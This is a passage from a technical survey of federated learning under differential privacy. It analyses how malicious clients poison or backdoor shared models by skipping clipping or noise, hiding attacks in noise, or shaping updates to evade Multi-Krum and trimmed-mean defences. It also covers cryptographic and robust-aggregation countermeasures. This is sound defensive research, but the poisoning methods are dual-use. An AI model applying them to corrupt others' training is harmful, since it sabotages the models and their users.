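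Stronger noise doesn't solve this problem. Each honest share has length $\sigma S\sqrt{d/m}$, so this is roughly the longest poisoned update that passes. The noise on the sum has standard deviation $\sigma S$ in the attacker's direction. The ratio between the two is

$$\frac{\sigma S\sqrt{d/m}}{\sigma S} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

which doesn't depend on $\sigma$. It is 32 in the example, so one client's push in one round is 32 times the noise, and raising $\sigma$ raises both equally. The check works much better for small tasks. With 10,000 parameters and 10,000 clients, the ratio is 1, and a poisoned update that passes can be only about 1.4 times as long as a clipped one.

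Restoring the bound $S$ requires checking the clipped vector before noise is added. A malicious client could then put its attack into the noise, so either someone else has to add the noise or the client has to prove that it generated the noise as prescribed. If the server adds the noise to the sum, as in two of Google's keyboard models, the clients have to trust it with the exact total.

Checking the size of each client's noise isn't enough either, because each client's noise must also be independent of the others'. In Li and colleagues' attack, cooperating clients each draw proper Gaussian noise and subtract the group's average from it. Every update then looks noisy, but the group's noise adds up to zero.

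### Ways to enforce the clipping

Clients can attach a zero-knowledge proof, which shows the server that a hidden vector is short without revealing anything else about it. This restores the assumption that every update respects the clipping bound, even though a single server sees only the sum. *Armadillo* (2025) uses such proofs to check both the Euclidean length and the largest entry. The second check is needed because the arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 100, for example, an entry of 10 has a square of 100, which counts as 0, so a long vector could appear to have length zero. The proof must also be tied to the message, or a client could prove that one vector is short and send another.

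These proofs can require a lot of computation and communication. *DP-BREM* (2023) has clients clip their own vectors and uses an existing system, EIFFeL, to check the length of the clipped vectors. Clipping under encryption would require divisions and comparisons, which are far more demanding than a check. Even so, each client's computation and traffic grow with the product of the number of clients, the number of malicious clients and the model size. With 1,000 clients, ten of them malicious, and a million parameters, that product is ten billion, which is too much for a phone.

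Another approach divides the server's job between two or more servers run by different organisations. Each client splits its update into random-looking pieces that add up to the update and sends one piece to each server. No server learns anything from its own piece, but together they can check the update's length. In *PRECAD* (2021), two servers detect any client that hasn't clipped its update, apart from a negligible chance due to rounding. *Differential Secrecy for Distributed Data* (2022) proves a similar limit, and *PINE* (2023) makes the length check more efficient and mentions attackers who send "boosted gradients" as a reason for checking. This restores clipping that no client can skip, and the servers can add the noise too. The servers must not pool their pieces, since that would let them reconstruct every update. Sedimo and colleagues say that a company often struggles to find a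 partner that verifiably doesn't cooperate with it.

Trusted hardware allows clipping and noise to be applied centrally again. Google's newest system, for example, does both inside secure enclaves. This approach still assumes that nobody can break into the hardware, and Jiang and colleagues point to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as a chip's timing or power use.

Of these approaches, enclaves and cooperating servers can control both the clipping and the noise. A proof of bounded length controls only the clipping, which is the step that matters most for poisoning. If the operator counts only the honest clients' noise and allows for the missing shares, the certificates from earlier sections apply again with slightly weaker noise. The operator must still prevent malicious clients from using their noise to carry an attack.

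### Skipping the steps under local differential privacy

Without secure aggregation, the server receives each update separately, and each client adds enough noise to protect its own data. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, tested what attackers can do to accuracy in this setting. (This is not the Wang whose team designed the edge-case backdoors.) They compared three protocols:

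- LDPSGD is DP-SGD on every client, as in earlier sections.
- PrivateFL also gives each client a private layer that adapts its data to the shared model and never leaves the device.
- LDP-FL replaces every parameter with one of two permitted values, chosen at random so that the average is correct.

In LDP-FL, suppose a layer's parameters lie between $c - r$ and $c + r$. The client may send only

$$c \pm r\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

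At $\varepsilon = 1$, with $c = 0$ and $r = 1$, the two values are 2.16 and −2.16. An honest client with a parameter of 0.5 sends the positive value about 62% of the time, so the values it sends average 0.5. A malicious client can choose which value to send. The server can check that it received a permitted value, but not that the client chose it at random.

Restricting clients to a permitted range of values limits how much they can exaggerate, but two attackers among 20 clients can still shift every averaged parameter by about 0.2. This is a large change because most parameters in a layer are much closer to the centre of the range than to its edge. Stronger privacy allows larger shifts. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the permitted values are about ±20, and the same two attackers can shift each parameter by about 2.

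Wang and colleagues tried two main attacks. In reversed training, the attacker trains its model to make more mistakes. In the targeted attack, it produces a bad model this way, guesses what the honest clients will send, and calculates the update that would make the average equal the bad model. This is model replacement with a different aim. Each attack has a version that adds the noise and one that skips it. The table gives the percentage of test images that the final model got wrong, with two attackers among 20 clients and no defence. Random guessing among the ten classes would get 90% wrong.

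| Protocol and data | No attack | Reversed, with noise | Reversed, no noise | Targeted, with noise | Targeted, no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, Fashion-MNIST | 22 | 56 | 55 | 90 | 90 |
| LDPSGD, CIFAR-10 | 37 | 61 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| PrivateFL, Fashion-MNIST | 22 | 49 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| PrivateFL, CIFAR-10 | 37 | 59 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| LDP-FL, Fashion-MNIST | 19 | 48 | 87 | 89 | 88 |
| LDP-FL, CIFAR-10 | 22 | 54 | 52 | 86 | 85 |

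Fashion-MNIST consists of small pictures of clothes, and the CIFAR-10 rows are for a ResNet-18. Skipping the noise usually helped reversed training, sometimes a great deal. The targeted attack succeeded whether or not clients skipped the noise.

In the "with noise" version of the targeted attack on LDPSGD and PrivateFL, the attacker clips its gradients and adds noise while training the bad model, but then multiplies the model by $20/2 = 10$ to outweigh the others, so the attack is not protocol-following as this report uses the term. Neither protocol limits the length of the final update a client sends. The 90% in those rows therefore comes from a missing limit on length, as in the distributed protocol. The server does see individual updates here, so it could impose a loose limit, but the experiment had none.

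A second experiment added defences on Fashion-MNIST, with three attackers among 20 clients. Multi-Krum kept the ten updates closest to their neighbours. The trimmed mean dropped the five highest and five lowest values of each parameter and averaged the rest. This isn't practical for LDP-FL because each parameter can take only two values.

| Protocol and defence | No attack | Reversed, with noise | Reversed, no noise | Targeted, with noise | Targeted, no noise |
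|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDPSGD, Multi-Krum | 22 | 31 | 23 | 22 | 23 |
| LDPSGD, trimmed mean | 22 | 32 | 31 | 39 | 35 |
| PrivateFL, Multi-Krum | 22 | 23 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| PrivateFL, trimmed mean | 22 | 30 | 55 | 31 | 56 |
| LDP-FL, Multi-Krum | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Multi-Krum stopped almost all of these attacks. The only one that did noticeable damage kept its noise, which fits the finding that noise can hide an attacker. Multi-Krum also stopped the attackers who added no noise, although Li and colleagues found that it was more likely to select such updates. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues used a noise multiplier of 10.7, compared with 0.8 here. With so little noise, a reversed or tenfold update is still far enough from the honest ones for Multi-Krum to reject it.

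Wang and colleagues then designed attacks for each defence. Against Multi-Krum, the attacker keeps its update as close to the centre of the honest updates as the nearest honest update is. All the malicious clients send the same vector, so the distances between them are zero. Against the trimmed mean, the attacker keeps every parameter within the range of honest values that survive the trimming. Under LDPSGD and PrivateFL with Multi-Krum, three attackers out of 20 raised the error rate above 60%, and four raised it to nearly 80%. With the trimmed mean, three attackers brought it up to 90% on MNIST and above 50% on Fashion-MNIST.

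LDP-FL with Multi-Krum withstood more malicious clients on the two easier datasets, where the attack needed four or five of the 20 clients to do serious damage. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed only one or two, depending on the network.

These attacks rely on the attacker reading every honest client's update on its way to the server. Ordinary connection encryption would prevent that, and the attacker would then have to estimate the honest updates from its own data, which would probably weaken the attack. An attacker share of 5–25% is also realistic only in small federations. The attacks are still a threat to a group of 20 organisations that relies on one of these defences.

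Stronger privacy made LDPSGD and PrivateFL easier to attack. At $\varepsilon = 0.75$, one or two malicious clients among 20 were enough for a highly effective attack despite the defences. Stronger privacy adds more noise, which spreads honest updates further apart, so a malicious update can be further from their centre without standing out. Uneven data had a similar effect on Multi-Krum, and two attackers could then stop the model from learning. The trimmed mean worked better with very uneven data, possibly because the attackers' data was also uneven and gave their updates extreme parameter values, which the trimmed mean removed.

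### Is a client's software hard to alter?

Some researchers assume that attackers can poison their data but can't change the code that clips and adds noise. Xie and colleagues do so for their sample-level certificates. Li and colleagues' protocol-following attacker likewise takes over a client but lacks the operating-system privileges to alter the privacy code. If the assumption holds, clipping on the device gives the same protection as clipping on the server, and the cap $kS/m$ applies again.

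How easily an attacker can skip the clipping or the noise depends on who controls the device. A malicious app on somebody else's phone usually can't modify another app, and someone who only types poisoned text into a keyboard app doesn't change the app's code. A phone's owner, however, may be able to gain full control of it. In a hospital or bank, administrators control the machine that trains the model, so a dishonest or compromised administrator can replace the software.

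The attacker also doesn't have to alter the original program, because the server receives only messages and a different program could send well-formed ones. To rule this out, the device has to prove which software it is running, and that proof depends on hardware that its owner can't tamper with. The reply therefore depends on the client having trusted hardware, or at least an operating system that nobody has broken into.

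It also has to hold for almost every device. The Spanish keyboard model had about 4.2 million available phones and used 6,500 in each round. If an attacker had altered 420 of them (0.01%), about 48% of rounds would include at least one. With clipping on the server, each altered phone could move the average by at most $S/6{,}500$. With clipping on the phone and secure aggregation without length proofs, a single altered phone could move it by about $S$.

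## Can robust aggregation and privacy noise be combined with guarantees?

Clipping limits in advance how far malicious clients can push the model. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule such as the trimmed mean, and its limit depends on how closely the honest updates agree. It can protect better than clipping when honest updates are similar, but it protects less when they differ, and adding privacy noise to each client's update makes them differ more. Researchers have proved how much this reduces accuracy, and some have built systems that avoid much of the loss by adding the noise after the robust rule.

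### A guarantee that depends on agreement

Suppose $m$ clients send updates and at most $k$ of them are malicious. In the definition that Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026), in *GISKARD*, use, a rule $F$ is robust with coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every group $H$ of $m-k$ clients,

$$\lVert F(\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m) - \bar\Delta_H\rVert^2 \le \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{m-k}\sum_{i\in H}\lVert\Delta_i-\bar\Delta_H\rVert^2$$

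where $\bar\Delta_H$ is the average update of that group. The server doesn't know which group is the honest one, so the inequality has to hold for all of them, whatever the other $k$ clients send. The right-hand side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates.

A small example shows why the error bound has to include the variance among honest clients. Ten clients each send one number, and up to two may be malicious. Eight send 0 and two send 1. If the two are the attackers, the honest average is 0. If the attackers are among those who sent 0, the honest average is $2/8 = 0.25$. In the first case the honest clients all agree, so the rule must return 0. The inputs are the same in the second case, so the rule returns 0 there too and is wrong by 0.25. The honest variance in the second case is 0.1875, so $\kappa$ is at least $0.25^2/0.1875 = 1/3$. The same argument shows that $\kappa$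 is at least $k/(m-2k)$ for any rule with $m$ clients and up to $k$ attackers. No fixed bound on the error would hold, because the error would have been 25 if the two clients had sent 100 instead of 1.

With two attackers among 20 clients, the minimum $\kappa$ is 1/8, so the best robust aggregation rule can only guarantee an error below about 0.35 times the spread of the honest updates (the square root of their variance). A plain average of updates clipped to $S$ has an error of at most $2kS/m = 0.2S$ if no honest update exceeds $S$. Robust aggregation can therefore offer a tighter guarantee only when the honest spread is below about $0.57S$.

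Noise easily pushes the spread above that level. If each client adds noise of standard deviation $s$ per coordinate, the variance grows by about $s^2d$. With a million parameters and $s = 0.01$, the spread is at least 10, even if the updates themselves have length 1. The best possible guarantee then allows an error of 3.5. Attackers who leave out the noise can exploit this, because the honest updates become the outliers. Qi, Wang and Huang also found this in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, with 15% of clients malicious.

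### How large the batches would have to be

A client can reduce its noise by averaging over more records. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, calculated how many it would need for the aggregation rule to meet an older guarantee, the one behind Krum. This guarantee requires the rule's expected output to point roughly in the direction of the true gradient. A rule meets it if the honest gradients' standard deviation, divided by the length of the true gradient, is below a constant that depends on the rule. Among the rules they compared, minimum-diameter averaging (MDA), which averages the $m-k$ gradients that lie closest together, has the largest constant.

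Each client averages $b$ gradients of length at most $C$, so replacing one record changes the average by at most $2C/b$. The client scales its noise to that distance by the single-release rule from an earlier section, with $\varepsilon$ covering one step. The noise has length $s\sqrt d$, while the true gradient has length at most $C$. For MDA, the condition fails whenever the malicious share $p$ exceeds

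$$\frac{cb}{8\sqrt d + cb}, \qquad c = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\ln(1.25/\delta)}}$$

ResNet-50, an image classifier, has 25.6 million parameters. With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ and batches of 128 records, the limit on malicious clients is about 0.08%. Tolerating 20% would take batches of about 38,000. Guerraoui and colleagues give more than 5,000 because they use $\sqrt d$ without the constants. For Krum and the median, the batch has to grow with $\sqrt{md}$, so more clients require larger batches.

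The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so training may still work when it is broken, but without the proof. The paper therefore also reports a test on a model with only 69 parameters that recognises phishing websites. Five of the 11 clients were malicious. With batches of 50, training coped with either the noise or the attack alone but clearly suffered under both together. With batches of 500 it coped with both, although a batch of 10 was enough without noise or attackers.

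### The three-way trade-off

*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) replaced the restrictive condition with a definition like the one above and found a milder conflict. In its setting, the server runs the protocol correctly but may try to learn about clients' records from what it receives. Every client holds $n$ records, takes part in each step and adds enough noise to give each record $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-privacy over the whole training run.

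They proved that the model's loss on the honest clients' data must exceed the lowest possible loss by at least the order of

$$\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2mn^2} + \frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2n^2} + \frac{k}{m}\,G^2$$

where $G^2$ is the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average, so it measures how much clients' data differ. The table evaluates the terms for 20 clients, two of them malicious, with a million parameters, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $G = 0.1$. It leaves out constants and logarithms, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

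| Source of the error | Term | 1,000 records per client | 10,000 records per client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy noise alone | $d/(\varepsilon^2mn^2)$ | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Noise and malicious clients together | $(k/m)/(\varepsilon^2n^2)$ | 0.0000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Malicious clients and uneven data | $(k/m)\,G^2$ | 0.001 | 0.001 |

More data per client quickly reduces the error that privacy adds, but it doesn't help against attackers who hide among clients whose data differ. The joint term is $k/d$ times the privacy term, so it is negligible for any large model. The proof of the minimum error covers only small $\varepsilon$, below about 0.015 for 20 clients with 1,000 records. Allouah and colleagues also give an algorithm whose error matches the formula up to a factor of $\ln(1/\delta)$. That result allows $\varepsilon = 1$ and holds for strongly convex losses, which have a single bowl-shaped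 minimum.

The algorithm keeps the joint term small by measuring disagreement only in the direction where the honest updates differ most, using the largest eigenvalue of their covariance matrix. The definition above instead adds up the variance over all $d$ directions. Noise is spread over many directions, so it adds much less to the largest eigenvalue than to the total. With 18 honest clients and a million parameters, the total variance of the noise is about $10^6s^2$, but the largest eigenvalue of its covariance matrix is only about $56{,}000s^2$.

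Their rule, smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), looks at every possible group of $m-k$ clients, picks the one with the smallest largest eigenvalue and averages it. Its coefficient is

$$\kappa = \frac{4k}{m-k}\left(1+\frac{k}{m-2k}\right)^2$$

For two attackers among 20 clients, $\kappa$ is 0.56, so the noise lets attackers move the result by up to about $177s$. This adds no more error than privacy already causes, since the noise left in an honest average of 18 updates has length $236s$. With the coordinate-wise median or similar rules, the known upper bounds on the joint term are $d$ times as large. In the table's example, that term would be about 0.1, twice the term for noise alone.

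SMEA is slow because the number of groups grows rapidly. There are 190 ways to leave out two of 20 clients, but about 17 trillion ways to leave out ten of 100.

Clients also reduce the noise by sending momentum, a running average of their noisy gradients. If 90% of each new momentum vector comes from the previous one, the noise in it settles at about 23% of the noise in a single gradient, while a steady malicious push keeps its full size. Allouah and colleagues stress that privacy and robustness conflict because clients don't trust the server. Earlier work found that the two help each other when the server may see the raw data and only the published model has to be private.

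### More noise can narrow the gap between old and new data

The formula above concerns optimisation error, the excess loss on the training data. How well a model works on new data also depends on generalisation error, the gap between its loss on new data and on training data. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) studied this gap for almost the same algorithm, with SMEA but without momentum. More noise widened the gap under weak privacy but narrowed it towards zero under strong privacy.

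The proof measures how much replacing one training record can change the model's loss, since a model that depends heavily on single records generalises badly. Malicious clients can increase this dependence by first watching the honest clients' messages for some rounds to work out whether a certain record is present. They then send one harmful update if it is and another if it isn't, choosing each to fall within the spread of the honest updates so that SMEA keeps it.

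Noise has opposite effects on the two steps. It widens the honest spread, which gives the attackers more room, but it also makes the record harder to detect. Under weak privacy the detection still works, and the possible damage grows in proportion to

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{m-2k}}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{d}{m-k}}\right)$$

Detection fails more often as privacy gets stronger. Any $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private training still limits the effect of one record on the average loss to $(e^{\varepsilon}-1+\delta)$ times the highest possible loss. With negligible $\delta$, this bound is about 10.5% of that maximum at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, but 172% at $\varepsilon = 1$, which is no limit.

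This is compatible with the three-way trade-off, because a model badly degraded by noise performs equally poorly on training data and new data, so its generalisation error is near zero but its optimisation error is large. Total loss on new data can therefore rise while generalisation error shrinks. Boudou and colleagues add that practical privacy budgets usually fall in the weak regime, where noise increases both errors.

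In their experiments, seven clients with 200 records each trained small models, and one to three clients were malicious. By their formula, the tested noise levels correspond to $\varepsilon$ from about 27 down to about 0.11 at $\delta = 10^{-5}$. As noise increased, the gap first rose and then fell, both on artificial data and on the MNIST digits. A small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 behaved similarly, although the proof covers only convex losses. Results varied widely from run to run, and SMEA's running time limited the number of clients.

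### Adding the noise after the rule

If the noise comes after the aggregation rule, the rule compares updates without noise. The noise then has to hide only how far one record or client can move the rule's output. *DP-BREM* gives the example of the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, where one number may change by 1. The average can move by 0.2, but the median can move by 1. With more numbers, the average moves less, while the median can still move by 1 in the worst case. A rule that resists extreme updates can therefore need more privacy noise than an average.

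DP-BREM uses a rule that is close to an average. It protects single records and assumes a server that clients trust with their raw updates. A step works as follows:

1. Each client clips every record's gradient to length $C$, averages over a batch of about $b$ records and updates its momentum $v_{t,i}$.
2. The server subtracts the previous overall momentum $v_{t-1}$ from each client's momentum and clips the difference to length $S$.
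3. It averages the clipped differences, adds Gaussian noise once and adds the result to $v_{t-1}$.
4. It moves the model along the new overall momentum.

One record can change the sum of differences by at most $C/b$, so little noise is needed. A malicious client can change it by at most $S$, as with ordinary clipping, except that $S$ limits the distance from the previous momentum instead of from zero. Small malicious changes that look harmless in one round accumulate in the attacker's momentum, while the honest clients' random differences average out.

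The paper compares this with a version in which each client adds noise to its own gradients. If $\rho$ is the spread of honest gradients and $\sigma$ measures the noise, the error after a fixed number of steps is proportional to

$$(\rho+\sqrt d\,\sigma)\sqrt{1+k}\quad\text{(noise before)},\qquad \rho\sqrt{1+k+\sqrt d\,\sigma}\quad\text{(noise after)}$$

With $\rho = 1$ and $\sqrt d\,\sigma = 10$, three malicious clients raise the error from 11 to 22 if the noise comes before the aggregation rule, and from 3.3 to 3.7 if it comes after. These rates ignore constants and assume that honest clients' updates come from the same distribution. They also assume that the operator tunes the clipping bounds using $\rho$ and $k$, neither of which it normally knows.

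The choice of $S$ makes a large difference in practice. The next table gives the accuracy on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters in 62 classes, at $\varepsilon = 4$. The opposing attack (IPM) sends updates that differ strongly from the honest ones, while the disguised attack (MTB) sends updates close to them.

| Attack and malicious share | S = 0.5 | S = 1 | S = 2 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
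| None | 62.2% | 64.7% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Opposing, 10% | 40.7% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 51.4% |
| Opposing, 20% | 6.0% | 30.5% | 43.6% | 39.2% |
| Disguised, 10% | 59.1% | 60.5% | 53.5% | 54.5% |
| Disguised, 20% | 55.4% | 53.7% | 47.7% | 42.6% |

When 20% of clients are attackers, the tightest clipping bound works best against a disguised attack but fails almost completely against an opposing one. An operator who can't predict the attack would probably choose a bound of about 2 and accept a loss of 15 to 19 points.

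Across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, DP-BREM generally lost the least accuracy as the share of malicious clients grew, while the accuracy of the version with noise on each client's gradients collapsed quickly. A median with noise added afterwards was inaccurate even without attackers, as the example with five numbers suggests. But on FEMNIST at $\varepsilon = 2$, ordinary clipping with central noise did better than DP-BREM.

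A second version, DP-BREM+, does not require a trusted server. Clients clip their own differences and prove it with the resource-intensive cryptographic check described earlier. They then generate the noise jointly from secret pieces, so that nobody knows or controls it. Malicious clients therefore can't hide an attack in the noise, which a length check alone would not prevent. The researchers did not run training with this cryptography, since it should produce the same model as DP-BREM.

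### A median computed from noisy counts

Touat and colleagues' system, Giskard, has no server and computes a private median without scaling the noise to the furthest one participant could move it. Suppose a parameter's value is between −1 and 1. Each participant compares their value with 0 and submits one bit, which is 1 if the value is 0 or less. If more than half of the bits are 1, the median is at most 0, and the next comparison uses −0.5. Ten such steps narrow the range to about 0.002.

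Each client can change a count by at most one, so the noise only has to hide a change of one, even if the median could change by much more. Clients split their bits into secret shares and send them to small committees of other clients, which are arranged in a tree and add up the shares. The committees also check that each secret value $x$ is 0 or 1 by testing whether $x(1-x) = 0$. The committee at the top adds jointly generated noise before anyone sees the count.

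Fewer than a quarter of the clients may be malicious. Without privacy noise, and ignoring a small rounding error, the squared distance between the result and the honest average is at most

$$2\cdot\frac{m-k}{\lceil m/2\rceil-k}$$

times the honest variance. At 24% malicious clients this factor is 5.8, and with none it is still 4. The median can therefore be far from the average when clients' data differ. In tests without noise, with 25 of 100 clients malicious, accuracy on MNIST under the strongest attack was 97% for evenly mixed data and 18% for very uneven data. A filter called CAF, a faster relative of SMEA, reached 97% on the same uneven data, but it is too expensive to compute under encryption.

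Where the noise was added mattered more than which aggregation rule was used. Touat and colleagues simulated 11,850 clients, 24% of them malicious, on a version of the EMNIST character dataset. Giskard was more accurate than local noise followed by the median or CAF in 11 of 12 combinations of attack and privacy level. Under one attack at $\varepsilon = 100$, Giskard reached 63% accuracy, compared with 16% for CAF and 10% for the median. When attackers flipped the signs of their updates, Giskard stayed near 91% even at $\varepsilon = 10$, about 56 percentage points ahead of both alternatives.

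The proof needs more clients than this experiment had. Each count has its own noise, and privacy loss accumulates over every parameter, round and comparison. For 10,000 parameters, 100 rounds and ten comparisons, $\varepsilon = 10$ at $\delta = 10^{-5}$ requires noise with a standard deviation of about 1,800 on each count. To cover the worst of the ten million counts with 99% probability, the theorem has to allow for an error of almost 12,000, about the number of clients in the experiment. With a million clients, the same error would be 1.2% of them.

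However, with a million clients, 10% of them malicious, the cryptography would require the busiest participant to send and receive about 2 terabytes to compute the median of a single parameter. Generating the noise accounts for about 90% of that traffic. The traffic grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so Giskard can't yet train even a small neural network at this scale.

### Filtering updates that the servers cannot read

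A detector can also run under encryption and compare updates without added noise. *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers that each hold a random-looking half of every update and must not cooperate. Computing distances between updates requires multiplying secret values, which takes a lot of communication, so the servers shorten the updates first.

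Both servers multiply their halves by the same public matrix of random +1s and −1s, which takes only additions and subtractions. For 32 clients, this reduces 11 million parameters to 2,332 numbers and, with high probability, changes squared distances by at most 10%. The servers use these short versions to filter clients, then average the full updates of those that pass. One round of FLAME's filter took about four hours without the shortening and a little over two minutes with it. Traffic in the setup phase fell from about 17,000 gigabytes to 3.5.

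The system hides individual updates but adds no privacy noise, so the published model can still leak data. The servers could add noise to the final sum, but one client's update can change which other updates pass the filter, so the sum could move by much more than one clipped update. Noise scaled to a single update would therefore not be enough to prove privacy.

### Where the proofs stop

| Work | Where the noise enters | What the proof covers | What the experiments covered |
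|---|---|---|---|
| Guerraoui and colleagues | Each client, before the rule | When a sufficient condition for robustness fails | 5 of 11 clients malicious, 69 parameters |
| Allouah and colleagues | Each client, before the rule | Excess training loss, with matching limits for strongly convex losses and under half malicious | Small-scale tests |
| Boudou and colleagues | Each client, before the rule | Generalisation error for convex losses | 1–3 of 7 clients malicious, small models |
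| *DP-BREM* | Once, after the clipped average | Speed of training when honest clients' data are alike | Up to 30% malicious on MNIST, small image models |
| Touat and colleagues | On each count | Distance from the honest average, under a quarter malicious | 24% of 11,850 clients malicious, with simulated cryptography |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nowhere | Filtering error that the shortening adds | Computing cost for up to 11 million parameters |

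The only model in the table with millions of parameters was trained without privacy noise. For neural networks, the evidence that adding noise after the aggregation rule works better comes mainly from experiments with small models. Attacker shares of 10–45% are also much more plausible in a group of hospitals than in a phone network.

These proofs limit how far the result can be from the honest average, or how much worse the model does on honest clients' data. Neither limit rules out a backdoor, because, as earlier sections showed, a backdoored model can stay close to a clean one and still score well on that data. Of the experiments described here, only those by Qi and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues include backdoors. The others measured ordinary accuracy or loss.

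A certificate based on $\varepsilon$ would cover backdoors if $\varepsilon$ protects everything a client contributes. Of the designs that add noise after robust aggregation, only Giskard's gives that kind of privacy. With its noise at $\varepsilon = 10$, one client's push-to-noise ratio is about 1.8. A prediction with confidences of 0.9 and 0.05 is safe only below a ratio of 1.46, so the certificate wouldn't protect it against even one malicious client.
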